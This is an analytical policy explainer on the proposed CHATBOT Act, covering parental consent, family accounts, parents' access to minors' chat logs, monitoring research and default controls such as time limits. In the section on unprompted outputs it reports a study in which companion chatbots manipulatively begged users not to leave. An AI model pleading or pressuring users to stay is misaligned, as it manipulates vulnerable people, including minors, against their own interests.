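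The pressure would be strongest on large services like ChatGPT, which have long histories of conversation and a lot to lose from an FTC case. They would probably extend what OpenAI already does, estimating everyone's age and asking for a selfie or an ID when an adult disputes the result. Most adults would then never show identification, but the company would still analyze their behavior for signs of age. EFF and Reason Foundation are right to expect more age checking, while universal ID checks seem unlikely under the April text. (Obtaining parental consent raises a separate problem, since a company must also have some way to tell that the adult is the parent.)

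ITIF proposes that Congress require phones and other devices to offer a "child flag", which a parent could switch on once to tell apps that the user is underage. A chatbot company that received the flag would almost certainly "know" under the bill that the user is a minor, and it would not have to collect anything from adults. If a child's parents never switched the flag on, the company would still have to rely on birth dates, conversations and predictions.

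## What must happen before a minor can have an account?

Sections 3 and 4 of the April text require a family account for a known child and a parent's consent for a known teen. Neither section explains how to reach a parent or check that the consent is genuine, so the bill relies on COPPA for both.

### Children under 13

Under the U.S. Senate's April text, if an 11-year-old enters her real birth date on a sign-up page, the company must require her to "create and maintain a family account" before she can use the chatbot. Section 5 gives the controls to a parent, so the company has to involve one, even though the quoted wording suggests that the child sets up the account herself. The company must also explain each control to the parent before the account opens.

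Section 3 doesn't require the company to check that the adult is the child's parent, but COPPA's consent rule does. The company would probably ask the child for a parent's email address, send the parent a notice, obtain consent and then let the parent set up the account. COPPA allows the company to collect the address for this purpose, but the company must delete it if the parent doesn't consent within a reasonable time.

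Parents can't choose an ordinary account for a minor, even with the strictest settings. Companies can also refuse to give minors an account. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, an EFF article by Mullin (2026), argues that many companies bar children under 13 because COPPA is hard to comply with. Companies with such a ban, including OpenAI, could keep it under the bill. Family accounts for young children might then be offered mainly by companies that want young customers.

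The April text has no rule for what happens to a family account when the child turns 13. She would no longer be a "child", so she would no longer need a family account. But the consent rule for teens applies only before a teen creates an account, and hers would already exist. A company could reasonably leave the account as it was.

### Teens aged 13 to 17

Before a known teen can create an account, the company must send a parent "direct notice" of the attempt and obtain verifiable parental consent. While doing so, it must offer the parent a family account.

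A 15-year-old might give the company his father's email address. If the father reads the notice and consents but turns down the family account, his son gets an ordinary account with most of the protective settings fixed at their strictest level. The father gets no right to read his son's conversations.

If the mother of another 15-year-old accepts the family account, the first steps are the same. The company must then explain the controls to her before the account opens, and she can adjust the settings and read her daughter's chats. A relaxed parent might want to control the settings without having access to the chats, but the bill doesn't separate the two powers. It also doesn't specify whether the mother could later close the family account and leave her daughter with an ordinary one.

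Either parent could later revoke consent, and the company would then have to "suspend, delete, or otherwise disable" the account. The April text sets no deadline for this and does not require the company to delete the teen's data, so a company could suspend the account and keep years of conversations. Parents of younger children have a stronger right under COPPA, since they can tell a company at any time to stop using a child's information and delete it.

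The bill has no procedure for parents who disagree. The company must notify "a parent" and obtain consent from "the parent", which suggests that one is enough. If a 15-year-old's mother consents and his father objects, the father can't revoke her consent, because section 4 gives that right only to the parent who consented. If the father refuses first, the boy can apparently try again with his mother's address. The father of an 11-year-old could still demand deletion under COPPA, which gives parents that right regardless of which one consented. The bill doesn't address custody orders or specify which parent controls a family account when both want to.

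### How a parent gives consent

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* (2013), which the agency amended in April 2025, accepts any method "reasonably calculated" to ensure that the person consenting is the child's parent. Under the methods it lists, a parent can:

- sign a form and return it by mail, fax or scan;
- make a payment with a card or an online system that notifies the account holder of each transaction;
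- talk to trained staff on a toll-free number or a video call;
- answer multiple-choice questions that a child of 12 or younger in the household couldn't reasonably answer;
- show a government ID, which the company checks against a database or compares with a picture of the parent's face;
- reply to an email or text message, after which the company takes a further step such as sending a confirmation or phoning.

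Email and text messages are the easiest methods for everyone, but a company may use them only if it doesn't "disclose" children's personal information, which means releasing it to outsiders or making it public. (Contractors that only help run the service don't count as outsiders.) A chatbot service that lets users publish their conversations might therefore need one of the stricter methods. Companies can also ask the FTC to approve new methods. The law firm McDermott predicts further amendments to the rule in *FTC issues COPPA Policy Statement*, so the list could change before any company has to use it for teens.

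The methods were not designed for teenagers. Questions that a 12-year-old couldn't answer may be easy for a 16-year-old who knows his mother's old addresses. Some teens have debit cards, and anyone can open a second email account and reply as a parent.

Even when a real adult responds, most of these methods show only that the person is an adult, or who they are. The list doesn't include a birth certificate or custody papers. A 16-year-old's adult cousin could sign the form or hold up a driver's license, and the company would have little reason to doubt him. Reason Foundation calls the bill vague on how to verify that an adult is the parent, and Mullin says companies will need practical ways to do it. A coalition of free-market and digital rights groups raised a similar problem with a different bill, the CHAT Act, warning that parents would have to prove legal guardianship before they could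 consent, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the CHAT Act*.

The CHATBOT Act probably wouldn't require companies to prove that an adult is the child's parent, because section 4(a)(4) accepts reasonable efforts under COPPA as compliance. A company that used an accepted method in good faith would therefore have a strong defense if the person claiming to be the parent was actually a cousin. This makes the rule easier to cheat, but it also means families wouldn't have to send birth certificates to every chatbot company their children want to try.

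This protection is loosely drafted. COPPA requires nothing for a 15-year-old, so read literally, the bill would protect a company that did nothing for a user of that age. A court would almost certainly reject that reading, because it would make the consent rule pointless, and would ask whether the company had done for the teen what COPPA requires for a child. The protection also covers the whole of section 4(a), which includes the duties to offer a family account and to fix the default settings. A company that obtained consent properly but never mentioned family accounts could therefore make a more plausible argument that it had complied with all of it. The senators presumably meant to protect only a company's efforts at notice and consent.

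Under Section 4(c), nothing in the section requires a company to demand government ID from a teen or a parent to prove their relationship or to give consent. The company may still ask for ID, but the COPPA rule would require it to delete a parent's ID promptly after checking it.

The definition of parental consent that the bill borrows from the U.S. Code's *Children's Online Privacy Protection* (2022) concerns a company's collection, use and disclosure of personal information, so the COPPA notice covers such things as what data the company wants to collect and which third parties would receive it. A parent who consents to an ordinary account could learn a lot about data sharing and nothing about whether the chatbot will play a romantic partner. The bill requires an explanation of the controls only before a parent creates a family account.

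### When a parent refuses or can't be reached

A 16-year-old whose parent refuses can't have an account. The same should be true if the parent never answers, because under the definition in the U.S. Code, the company's effort must aim to ensure that a parent "authorizes" the collection of data before it happens, and a parent who hasn't replied hasn't authorized it. A company might still argue that two unanswered emails were a reasonable effort and that it could now give the teenager an account.

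Many parents would leave a request for consent unanswered without meaning to refuse it. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023), writing about children's games, found that parents often don't know what verifiable parental consent is or why the law requires it, and that children tend to ask while their parents are cooking, driving or working. Parents might also reasonably mistake an unexpected email for a scam if it asks for a card number or a photo of a driver's license.

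The bill lets few people act in a parent's place. "Parent" includes a legal guardian, but apparently not an older sister, a school counselor or a grandmother who is raising a child without a court order. The April text has no exception for a 16-year-old who lives on his own, or even for one whom a court has declared legally independent of his parents.

A 16-year-old without consent could still chat without logging in, use an assistant inside a social network or enter a false birth date. The consent rule would therefore most affect teens who give their real ages.

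### Accounts that already exist

On the day the law took effect, companies would have to close accounts they knew belonged to minors if those minors lacked the required family account or parental consent. Reason Foundation expects "broad account shutdowns", which is plausible because most teens opened their accounts without either.

Companies would presumably spend the year after enactment asking parents for consent, although the bill doesn't require them to do so or to warn users before closing an account. It also doesn't give a teen the right to recover the old account if a parent consents late.

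After closing an account, the company must "immediately delete" all personal data that it collected from the user or that the user submitted. For 90 days after the closure, it must also give the user or a parent a copy of that data on request, in a form that an ordinary person can read and another program can process. These requirements conflict, because a company that has already deleted the data cannot provide a copy.

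One way to reconcile the two duties is to let the 90-day right delay the deletion. The company would close the account, stop using the data, answer requests for copies, and delete the remaining data after 90 days. The text supports this reading because the deletion duty is "subject to" the clause on copies, and a separate clause lets the company keep the minimum information it needs to comply with section 3, which includes the duty to provide copies.

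The other reading requires deletion on the first day. The company would then owe no copy, because it must provide one only "to the extent technically feasible" and can't copy data that no longer exists. This reading protects privacy better in the short term but leaves the right to a copy almost worthless. The first reading is more convincing, because a court would try to give both clauses some effect.

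The *RESET Act*, a discussion draft on online platforms from House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, combines the same two duties in much the same words, and also makes deletion "subject to" the right to a copy. The wording therefore looks borrowed, and its drafters presumably thought it would work. But it doesn't make clear what a company should do on the first day. The senators could fix this by requiring deletion once the 90 days are over.

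The House draft lets the user request the copy, while the CHATBOT Act lets a parent request it too. If a 16-year-old has used ChatGPT for two years without telling his parents, his father could ask for the data when the company closes the account. The data would probably include most of what the boy had typed, since COPPA's definition of personal information covers details about a person that a company links to an identifier. The boy wrote those messages before the law gave his father any claim to them. The clause on copies doesn't require the boy's consent or any check that the person asking is his father.

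### Should a teen need a parent's permission?

EFF opposes extending COPPA-style consent to teenagers. Mullin points out that federal law doesn't require a 17-year-old to get a parent's permission to borrow a library book, read Wikipedia or type a question into Google, and sees no reason to require it when she asks an AI assistant the same question. Every parent would have to go through the consent process, even those who turn down the family account.

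The library comparison is persuasive for a question about photosynthesis. It is much weaker for months of intimate conversation with an invented character, which no library book offers and which several of the lawsuits concern. The bill doesn't distinguish between these uses, so the 17-year-old would need the same permission for both. Mullin goes too far, however, in writing that the bill effectively treats a high school senior like an elementary school student, because the younger child must have a family account and the senior needs one only if a parent chooses it.

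The rule would be hardest on teens who have reason to fear their parents. A 16-year-old might want to ask how to leave an abusive home, or whether to tell a hostile family that he is gay. He couldn't have an account without giving the company a parent's address, and the notice sent there would reveal that he had tried to open one. The April text has no exception for danger at home.

The published criticism mentions this problem only briefly. EFF lists "family disputes" as one way the wrong person might get a teen's stored conversations. ITIF, which favors parental controls, observes that AI companions are available when lonely young people can't talk to a relative, or when the adults they trust are ill equipped to discuss mental health. It adds that these services also bring serious new risks.

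The sponsors want parents to be in charge. In *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms*, a release from Senator Brian Schatz's office, Curtis said the bill would help ensure that parents and "not algorithms" are in control. The release also stresses that family accounts are optional for teens. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* (2026), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention similarly argues that parents, not government or private companies, are fundamentally responsible for raising children.

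This is a reasonable answer for most families, but it doesn't help the 16-year-old. The family account is optional for his parent but not for him, and a controlling parent is the least likely to choose an account that keeps his conversations private. Neither the release nor the supporters' statements discuss abusive parents, though one supporter, the HSA Coalition, concedes that family accounts still depend on "the vigilance of parents and family". The committee version keeps parental consent for teens, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

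The committee approved the Youth AI Privacy Act on the same day. Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox* reports that this bill would restrict push notifications and long-term memory for minors, and that supporters like it because it doesn't place the full burden on parents. A teen in a hostile home could benefit from those limits without asking anyone's permission. But Megan Garcia would not have learned from the limits alone that her son was talking to a chatbot.

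## What could parents see of their children's chats?

A parent with a family account could read everything a child or teen types to a chatbot and all of its replies. Section 5(a)(3) of the U.S. Senate's April text gives the parent access to "a full record of the conversations and activity" of the minor. ChatGPT and Meta AI already have parental controls, but neither lets parents read any messages.

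A mother who only consents to her son's ordinary account gets no such right, even after an emergency. If she later opens a family account, the record would apparently include what he wrote before she had access. The clause has no starting date, and a record that began the day she signed up would probably not count as "full".

For children under 13, the right departs less from existing law. COPPA already lets parents review the personal information a company has collected from their child, which could cover much of what a nine-year-old tells a chatbot. But parents have to ask for it, and probably few know they can, whereas the bill would give them continuous access.

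### The record and the tools for reading it

The bill doesn't define "conversations" or "activity". A conversation presumably includes both the minor's messages and the chatbot's replies. "Activity" most likely adds the times of each session, the files a minor uploads and the images the chatbot makes. It could also cover what the chatbot does on the minor's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a linked teen's account can include a built-in browser that visits public websites and a tool that runs code. A full record would presumably list the sites visited.

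The same clause requires features that let the parent "monitor, analyze, and understand, at scale" all of this material. "At scale" makes sense even for one child, because a teen who sends 50 messages a day sends about 18,000 a year and gets as many replies. A parent scrolling through months of homework questions could easily miss messages like the ones that OpenAI's system allegedly flagged in Adam Raine's case.

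The April text sets no minimum for these features. A search box might be enough, although "analyze" suggests more, such as a count of topics or an AI-written summary. Summaries would sometimes be wrong. They could mistake a short story about suicide for a confession and cause distress at home, or miss a coded remark and reassure a parent who ought to worry.

A compliant dashboard for a 14-year-old might contain:

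- a transcript of every conversation, with the photos and documents he uploaded;
- an activity log with entries like "Tuesday, 9:10 to 10:45 p.m., 64 messages, two images created";
- a search box and a weekly summary, which might show that half his messages concerned schoolwork and a fifth concerned one friend;
- an alert that he had tried to keep chatting after his time ran out;
- the settings themselves, including the time limit.

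The company couldn't replace the transcript with the summary, because the bill requires both the record and the tools for analyzing it. It could still show the summary first and make parents click through to the messages, which many would probably never do.

### Alerts when a minor gets around a control

Section 5(a)(4) lets the parent receive "customized notifications or other alerts" when the minor "attempts to bypass, disable, or violate" a control, even if the attempt fails.

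The clause covers only the controls in paragraph (1), which include time limits, rewards, notifications and payments. The limit on chatbot memory is in paragraph (2) and the chat log is in paragraph (3). A child who deleted a conversation before a parent could read it might therefore not trigger an alert. The FTC could argue that paragraph (1) covers "privacy and account settings" in general, and that deleting chats falls under those settings.

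A child can most easily get around a family account by logging out, borrowing a friend's phone or opening a second account with a false birth date. A company usually can't connect that activity to the family account. A court would be unlikely to require an alert about something the company couldn't detect, so the alerts parents receive would mostly be about clumsy attempts to get around the account.

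The alerts in the April text concern only the controls, not what the minor writes. A parent could get an alert when a girl tried to turn her badges back on but not when she described a plan to hurt herself. The committee version's notice to parents about suicide risk seems more useful than any alert in the April text.

### What the April text leaves open

The April text doesn't specify how long a company must keep the log. If a company deletes all chats after 30 days, it can argue that it gave the parent the full record it had. An enforcer could answer that the record isn't full if it leaves out eleven months of a year's chats. For children under 13, COPPA lets a company keep personal information only as long as reasonably necessary, which adds pressure to delete. Section 7(c) of the bill sets a similar limit on data that a company "voluntarily collects" to comply, but that limit probably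 doesn't cover the log, because the bill requires companies to provide it.

Deleted and temporary chats raise a related problem. ChatGPT lets ordinary users delete conversations, and it offers temporary chats that don't appear in their history. If a minor with a family account could do the same, the parent's right would be easy to defeat. If not, the company would have to remove these features or keep a copy for the parent after the teen pressed "delete". The word "full" favors the parent, since a record that the minor can edit is not a full one. A 16-year-old would then have less power to erase an embarrassing question than any adult user. (Clearing the chatbot's memory is a separate matter and would leave the log intact.)

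Spoken conversations surely count, but the bill doesn't specify whether the parent gets the audio or a transcript. A transcript would be safer for the company because COPPA treats a recording of a child's voice as personal information in its own right. Images are harder to handle. The April text doesn't exempt a photo of a rash or an intimate picture that a teen might upload, but companies presumably couldn't pass on a sexual image of a minor, even to a parent, without breaking other laws.

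The bill doesn't require companies to tell minors that a parent can read their chats. Besides the explanation for the parent, section 5(c) requires only a plain disclosure beside each default setting. A teenager might find that disclosure in a menu, but an eight-year-old probably wouldn't. Responsible companies would add a notice voluntarily. Otherwise, a minor could confide in a chatbot for months without realizing that a parent could read the chats.

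The most serious omission is an exception for suspected abuse by the parent who holds the account. If a 12-year-old tells a chatbot that her father hits her, he could read it that evening, along with the chatbot's advice on whom to call. The company would have no clear authority to withhold the passage. ITIF recommends that Congress require AI companions in roles like those of teachers or therapists to report abuse, much as those professionals must. If that duty were added to the April text, a company could report the father and also show him the conversation behind the report. An exception would fix this, although companies would then have to judge which accusations were credible.

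Parents' access would probably end when the minor turns 18, because the bill gives parents rights only over a "child or teen user". The bill does not cover transcripts that a parent has already saved.

### What parents can see today

OpenAI and Meta, the two companies with the most detailed public descriptions of their controls, have both decided against letting parents read chats.

In ChatGPT, a parent and a teen can link their accounts if one sends an invitation and the other accepts. Either can unlink later. If the teen does, the parent is notified but immediately loses the parental controls. Linking doesn't let the parent see conversations, chat history or real-time activity, and OpenAI's support staff won't provide transcripts either. The bill doesn't specify whether a teen could leave a family account alone, but allowing that would make little sense under a law meant to put parents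 in charge.

OpenAI notifies a linked parent in a few situations that the April text doesn't cover. Trained reviewers look for serious self-harm concerns and for behavior that may indicate disordered eating, and the company also sends a notice if it deactivates the teen's account over conversations about violence. The message briefly describes the type of concern and doesn't quote the chat. OpenAI warns that the system may miss some cases and doesn't monitor chats in real time. Even so, these notices could be more useful than a complete log to a parent who seldom opens a dashboard.

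OpenAI launched the current teen version of ChatGPT on August 18, 2026, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Placing a teen in this version doesn't link them to a parent. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* describes parental controls as a separate layer. It also reports that the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, ran a test with a simulated teen account in November 2025 and found weaknesses including delayed enforcement and exposure to risky content. The test predates the teen version, so it is weak evidence about the current controls. OpenAI still cautions that some changes take effect only in new conversations.

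Meta shows parents the topics of their teens' chats instead of transcripts. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a supervising parent can see up to ten topics from the last seven days, and the teen can see the same list. A question about photosynthesis would appear as "Academics", and a request for help with a friend's family troubles as "Relationships".

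These labels are vague. "Relationships" covers friendships, couples, self-identity and interactions with AI, and the parent sees all the possible sub-topics whichever one the teen asked about. A parent could therefore see "substance use and recovery" under the health topic when the teen had asked about a sprained ankle. Very short messages may produce no topic. The list does include the topics of questions that Meta AI refused to answer, according to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026).

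Meta expanded these tools several times in 2026. In July it began telling parents who use Instagram supervision if their teen discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta AI, and said it was building ways to alert first responders to an imminent risk (*Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations*). In October it brought supervision to the standalone Meta AI app, where parents again see topics but not conversations (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Later that month it announced alerts for parents whose teens repeatedly search for self-harm content on Facebook (Bell, 2026, *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content*).

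Google manages children's use of Gemini through Family Link, its general parental-control app. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that Google would open Gemini to children under 13 with Family Link accounts and let their parents turn it off. WSB-TV reported that Character.AI banned minors from its service in late 2025. Anthropic also bars minors from Claude, so it has no parental dashboard.

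The table compares the family account in the April text with the services whose policies are clearest.

| | Linked accounts | Transcripts for parents | Topics and alerts | Time limits | Memory controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Family account (April text)** | Required under 13; parent's choice for teens | Full record | Tools to analyze the record; alerts about attempts to get around controls | Parent sets them | Parent sets a limit |
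| **ChatGPT** | Optional; either side can unlink | No | Alerts about serious self-harm concerns, possible disordered eating and deactivation over violence | Quiet hours, when the teen can't use ChatGPT | Parent can switch off saved memories |
| **Meta AI** | Optional supervision | No | Up to ten topics from the last seven days; alerts about suicide and self-harm | Limits and breaks for Facebook, Instagram or Messenger as a whole | None among the listed controls |
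| **Character.AI and Claude** | Minors barred | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

ITIF complains that the bill's time and memory limits would "attempt to legislate what most platforms already have in place". That is roughly true of time limits, but the bill would also require parental access to chat logs, which OpenAI and Meta have chosen not to build.

### How many families use such controls

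There are few published figures on adoption. Meta reported in April that the number of American teens enrolled in supervision had more than doubled in a year, but did not give the starting number. Enrollment may still be low. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teens on Instagram had supervision switched on at the end of 2022, and that only a single-digit percentage of their parents had adjusted any settings.

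Snapchat's figure was lower still, at about 2%. Evan Spiegel, its chief executive, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2024 that about 400,000 of the app's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States had linked their accounts to a parent's. These numbers are old and concern social networks, but they suggest that most parents don't look for optional controls.

The bill would probably raise adoption, which is likely so low now partly because parents don't know such options exist, since they would hear about family accounts during sign-up. But a parent who opens an account and accepts the strict default settings may never look at the chat log.

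The April text would eventually lead to better figures on how many parents adopt family accounts and how well each control works. Section 11 orders the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report on both. The report would be due two years after the law took effect, or three years after enactment.

### The dispute over surveillance

The sponsors present access to chats as part of ordinary parental responsibility. Senator Curtis's office lists controls "to access and monitor a child's conversations" among the bill's main requirements. On this view, it is strange that a company holds a child's chats but the child's mother can't see them. Much of the argument's force comes from the lawsuits, because several of the parents learned what their children had been typing only after a death.

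Some parents already pay to monitor what their children encounter online. Titania Jordan of Bark, which sells such monitoring and so profits from parents' worries, told WSB-TV that chatbots "are forming relationships with your children that are leading them astray".

Mullin, writing for EFF, objects that Congress would impose "a single, highly invasive model" of supervision on every family. Parents have different expectations for an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old, yet companies would have to build the same monitoring system for both. The bill's text supports this, because access to the log doesn't narrow as the minor gets older. A parent could decide not to read a 17-year-old's chats, but the 17-year-old would have to trust that the parent hadn't read them.

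Mullin would let parents who want family accounts choose services that offer them. That is a weak answer for the parent of a ChatGPT user, because OpenAI offers no such account and a teenager is unlikely to switch to a service with more surveillance. Parents can ask to see the phone, but the teen would know about the check and could delete chats first. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether this makes a phone check better or worse than a dashboard.

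EFF also warns that a "permanent, centralized record" of teens' conversations would attract hackers, identity thieves and people suing the family, and that the bill requires the records without addressing those dangers. The April text sets no retention period, so "permanent" is an overstatement. Chatbot companies already store most conversations on their own servers, so the bill wouldn't newly centralize them. It would add to the risk in two narrower ways. It could stop companies from letting minors erase chats, and it would make each log accessible through the parent's account as well. An ex-husband who knew the mother's password, for example, could read the daughter's messages without using the daughter's phone.

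The required analysis tools might add a third risk, because a hacker who stole their summaries could find the sensitive material without searching through 18,000 raw messages. The April text sets no security standard for the messages or the summaries, although COPPA and the FTC's general powers would still apply.

Reason Foundation makes both complaints, arguing that services would have to collect more sensitive data and follow a rigid government design. For chat logs, the second complaint is more convincing. A company that found brief alerts protected teens better than transcripts could add the alerts, but would still have to provide the transcripts.

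ITIF is more sympathetic to parents and accepts that they may often have a legitimate safety interest in seeing the logs. But it worries about exposing subjects that young people take to chatbots because they feel unable to raise them at home, such as sexual orientation, health or relationships. It is also particularly concerned about older adolescents, who need more independence, and children whose parents "do not have their best interests in mind". In ChatGPT, OpenAI lets a parent switch off a teen's Health feature, which can connect to medical data, but keeps the teen's conversations there private. The April text would change this by opening those conversations to any parent with a family account.

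As a middle course, a company could routinely give parents summaries and safety alerts, and open the full transcript only after a serious warning or with the teen's knowledge. This could have helped in a case like Adam Raine's. It would not be enough to comply with the April text, which gives parents unconditional access to the full record.

### Research on monitoring teenagers

The best studies of parental monitoring predate chatbots, and they support the bill's sponsors less than one might expect. For years, psychologists measured monitoring by how much parents knew about their teenagers' lives. Parents who knew more tended to have better-behaved children, so many researchers advised parents to keep closer track of their teenagers.

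Stattin and Kerr (2000, *Parental Monitoring*) tested where that knowledge came from. They surveyed 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents, and separated what teens volunteered from what parents learned by asking questions or setting rules. Most of what parents knew came from what the teens chose to tell them, and this disclosure was also the source most closely linked to lower delinquency. A single survey can't show whether disclosure reduces delinquency, since teens who behave well also have less to hide.

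The same researchers and William Burk addressed that problem in *A Reinterpretation of Parental Monitoring in Longitudinal Perspective* (2010), which followed 938 seventh and eighth graders and their parents over time. The teens' disclosure predicted how much their parents later knew, but the parents' monitoring efforts did not.

Reading a teenager's chats is closer to the perceived invasions of privacy studied in *I Still Haven't Found What I'm Looking For* (Hawk and colleagues, 2013). The study followed 497 Dutch adolescents, who were about 13 at the start, and both of their parents for three years. When teens felt that their parents were invading their privacy, the parents knew less about their lives a year later. For mothers, this seemed to be because the teens had become more secretive. The study measured the teens' perceptions, so its findings may apply more to snooping that feels unfair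 than to oversight that a family has agreed on.

Laird, Marrero and Sentse, however, found in *Revisiting Parental Monitoring* (2010) that parents' questions were associated with less antisocial behavior among young adolescents who spent a lot of time unsupervised. A teenager using a chatbot alone is also unsupervised, but asking her about her chats is different from reading them, and the bill makes only reading them easier.

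*A Matter of Control or Safety?* (Ghosh et al., 2018) reports a survey of 215 parents and their teens, aged 13 to 17, on parental monitoring apps. Parents who allowed their teens little autonomy were the most likely to use the apps, and greater parental control was associated with more online risks, including victimization. This doesn't show that the apps cause harm; parents may well install them because something has already gone wrong.

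None of these studies tested access to chatbot conversations, so their findings may not apply. A parent who snoops usually sees fragments, while a family account would supply the whole conversation even if the teen stopped talking at home. Parents could end up knowing more, at least until the teen moved to another chatbot or started chatting without an account. The studies also mostly measured delinquency and parents' general knowledge. They can't show whether a chat log would help a parent prevent a suicide, and a system that slightly damaged trust in many families might still save some lives. Their subjects were mostly teenagers, so they are a poor guide to what parents should see of an eight-year-old's chats.

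Relying on children to tell their parents about problems also has a weakness, because many of those in the Common Sense Media survey who had encountered something inappropriate while using a chatbot hadn't told a trusted adult.

For teens, the research is more consistent with oversight they know about than with secret reading. On its help page, Meta advises parents to look at the list of topics with their teen, a recommendation it developed with the Cyberbullying Research Center. Parents could use a family account the same way. The senators could easily encourage this by requiring companies to tell minors, in words an eight-year-old understands, that a parent can read what they write.

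## How would time limits and the other default controls work?

The six controls in section 5(a)(1) of the U.S. Senate's April text would let a parent with a family account limit a minor's time with the chatbot, switch off rewards, notifications, payments and unprompted outputs, and require regular notices that the chatbot is AI. Unlike chat logs, which help only if a parent reads them, these controls would mostly keep working even if the parent never opened the dashboard again.

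### What each control would do

**Time limits.** The parent must be able to limit "the amount of time" the minor spends using the chatbot. The April text doesn't define "using", so a company could count every minute the app is open or only the minutes when the minor is active. It could also set the limit by the day or by the week. A curfew alone might not comply, because it controls when a teen can chat rather than for how long, so OpenAI might have to add a daily cap to the quiet hours it already offers.

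A daily time limit is an imprecise way to address the drift into unsafe behavior that worries the sponsors, because a teen with 30 minutes a day could continue the same conversation for months. The separate limit on chatbot memory addresses drift more directly.

**Rewards.** This control covers badges and other incentives based on how often, how long or in what way a minor uses the chatbot. It would remove a seven-day streak, or an outfit a character "earns" after an hour of conversation. ITIF warns that a child might give up sleep to unlock such a reward. ITIF also gives the example of a companion that becomes "sad" when a user misses a day. That is harder to fit into the clause because it punishes absence instead of rewarding use.

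Turning off **notifications** would stop a companion app from sending a character's message to a child's phone during class. It would also stop a notice that a long research task had finished, because the clause has no exception for useful alerts.

**Financial transactions.** A parent could block any transaction "made available while using" the chatbot, such as a subscription, virtual coins or a purchase from a shop inside the chat. A parent could probably still buy a subscription on the company's website, outside the chatbot.

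**Unprompted outputs.** The parent could stop the chatbot from producing anything that is "not in response to the input of a user". This is clearly aimed at companion chatbots that start conversations. It wouldn't stop a chatbot from ending its answers with a question or an offer of more help, as many do, because those are part of a reply.

It probably wouldn't cover a companion chatbot that begs a user to stay, either. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot answered participants' goodbyes with messages such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" Such a message is manipulative, but it responds to what the user typed. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a policy report for Virginia's legislature by its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), proposes a more direct rule prohibiting manipulative designs that make it harder to leave a chat than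 to stay.

AI agents raise a different problem, if the bill covers them at all. If a 17-year-old tells an agent on Sunday to look for scholarships every morning, Tuesday's list is arguably a response to that instruction. But if the agent finds an essay deadline in his email and writes a draft without being asked, the draft is unprompted. The April text also doesn't define "output". An email that the agent sends unprompted should count, since the agent generates the text, but it is less clear that accepting a calendar invitation would.

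The parent could require the company to display **transparency labels**, which are notices shown at set intervals. Each notice must say that the chatbot is AI and not a person, and that AI generates its outputs. It stays on the screen until the user dismisses it or leaves the chatbot. The definition doesn't require the company to read the notice aloud, so the rule works poorly when someone is talking to the chatbot with the phone in a pocket.

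### The most protective default

Section 5(b)(1) requires every control to default to the option that gives "the most protective level of control". If a parent creates a family account for a 10-year-old and changes nothing, the strict settings stay on. This matters because, judging by the social media figures, few parents adjust optional controls.

Section 4(a)(3) fixes the six controls at these defaults for a teen with an ordinary account. The table shows the likely effect on a 16-year-old.

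| Control | Most protective setting | Effect on a 16-year-old without a family account |
|---|---|---|
| **Time limit** | Unclear | Could range from no access to several hours a day |
| **Rewards** | Off | No streaks or badges |
| **Notifications** | Off | Has to open the app to see whether a task has finished |
| **Financial transactions** | Off | Can't buy a paid plan inside the chatbot, even with his own money |
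| **Unprompted outputs** | Off | No messages or work that he didn't ask for |
| **Transparency label** | On; interval unclear | Has to keep dismissing the notice |

Only a parent who opens a family account can loosen these settings, and that account also gives the parent the full chat log. Oddly, a mother who trusts her son and chooses an ordinary account to respect his privacy leaves him with tighter controls than a mother who can read everything her son types. If the first mother later wants to give her son another hour for schoolwork, she has to open a family account and get access to his conversations too.

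The fixed settings are the same for a 13-year-old and for someone about to turn 18. Letting parents adjust the six controls on an ordinary account would solve much of this problem without giving them access to the chat log.

### A time limit with no number

The April text doesn't specify how many minutes a minor may use a chatbot or direct the FTC to choose a number. A 16-year-old with an ordinary ChatGPT account might need 40 minutes of help with chemistry, then an hour on a history essay. Whether he could finish would depend on what "most protective" means.

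Read literally, this could mean a default time limit of zero, because zero is the most restrictive limit a parent could set. That would be workable for a younger child, whose family account would stay locked until the parent chose a limit. But it would be absurd for the 16-year-old. His mother would have consented to an account he could never use, and she couldn't unlock it without opening a family account. A court would probably reject this reading because it would make the ordinary teen account pointless.

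A short daily cap avoids that result, but nothing in the bill shows how short it should be. A 15-minute cap would cut the boy off partway through his chemistry, while a one-hour cap would let him finish it and get a third of the way through his essay. The FTC could argue that a company's two-hour default isn't the most protective because one hour would protect more, but the same argument applies to any cap above zero.

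The company could also set the default cap by choosing which limits to offer parents. Section 5(b)(1) refers to "the option" that is most protective, which suggests comparing the settings in the product. If OpenAI let parents choose two, four or six hours, the default would be two, and the boy could finish his homework. This is the most workable reading, but it lets a company weaken the default by offering only long limits. The FTC could object that a menu starting at eight hours doesn't really let a parent limit a child's time, but it would have a harder case against a menu starting at two.

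The companies would have to make this choice before the Government Accountability Office published its report on the law, which must recommend the "most protective or ideal level of control". The words "or ideal" suggest that the drafters knew the most protective level might not be the ideal one, but the default rule requires the most protective level.

The time-limit clause also doesn't require a company to offer separate limits for schoolwork and romantic role-play, or to let a minor continue during an emergency. A hard cutoff might have interrupted some of the long conversations in the lawsuits, but it could also cut off a teenager who had just begun to describe suicidal thoughts. A sensible company would show crisis resources before closing the chat, but the April text doesn't require it to.

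The limit would apply to each service separately. When the 16-year-old's time on ChatGPT ran out, he could switch to Gemini and then Copilot if he had accounts there. He could also switch to an exempt tutoring product, which might be good, or to an assistant inside a social network, which probably wouldn't be. The bill doesn't require companies to share usage figures, so no company would know his total time.

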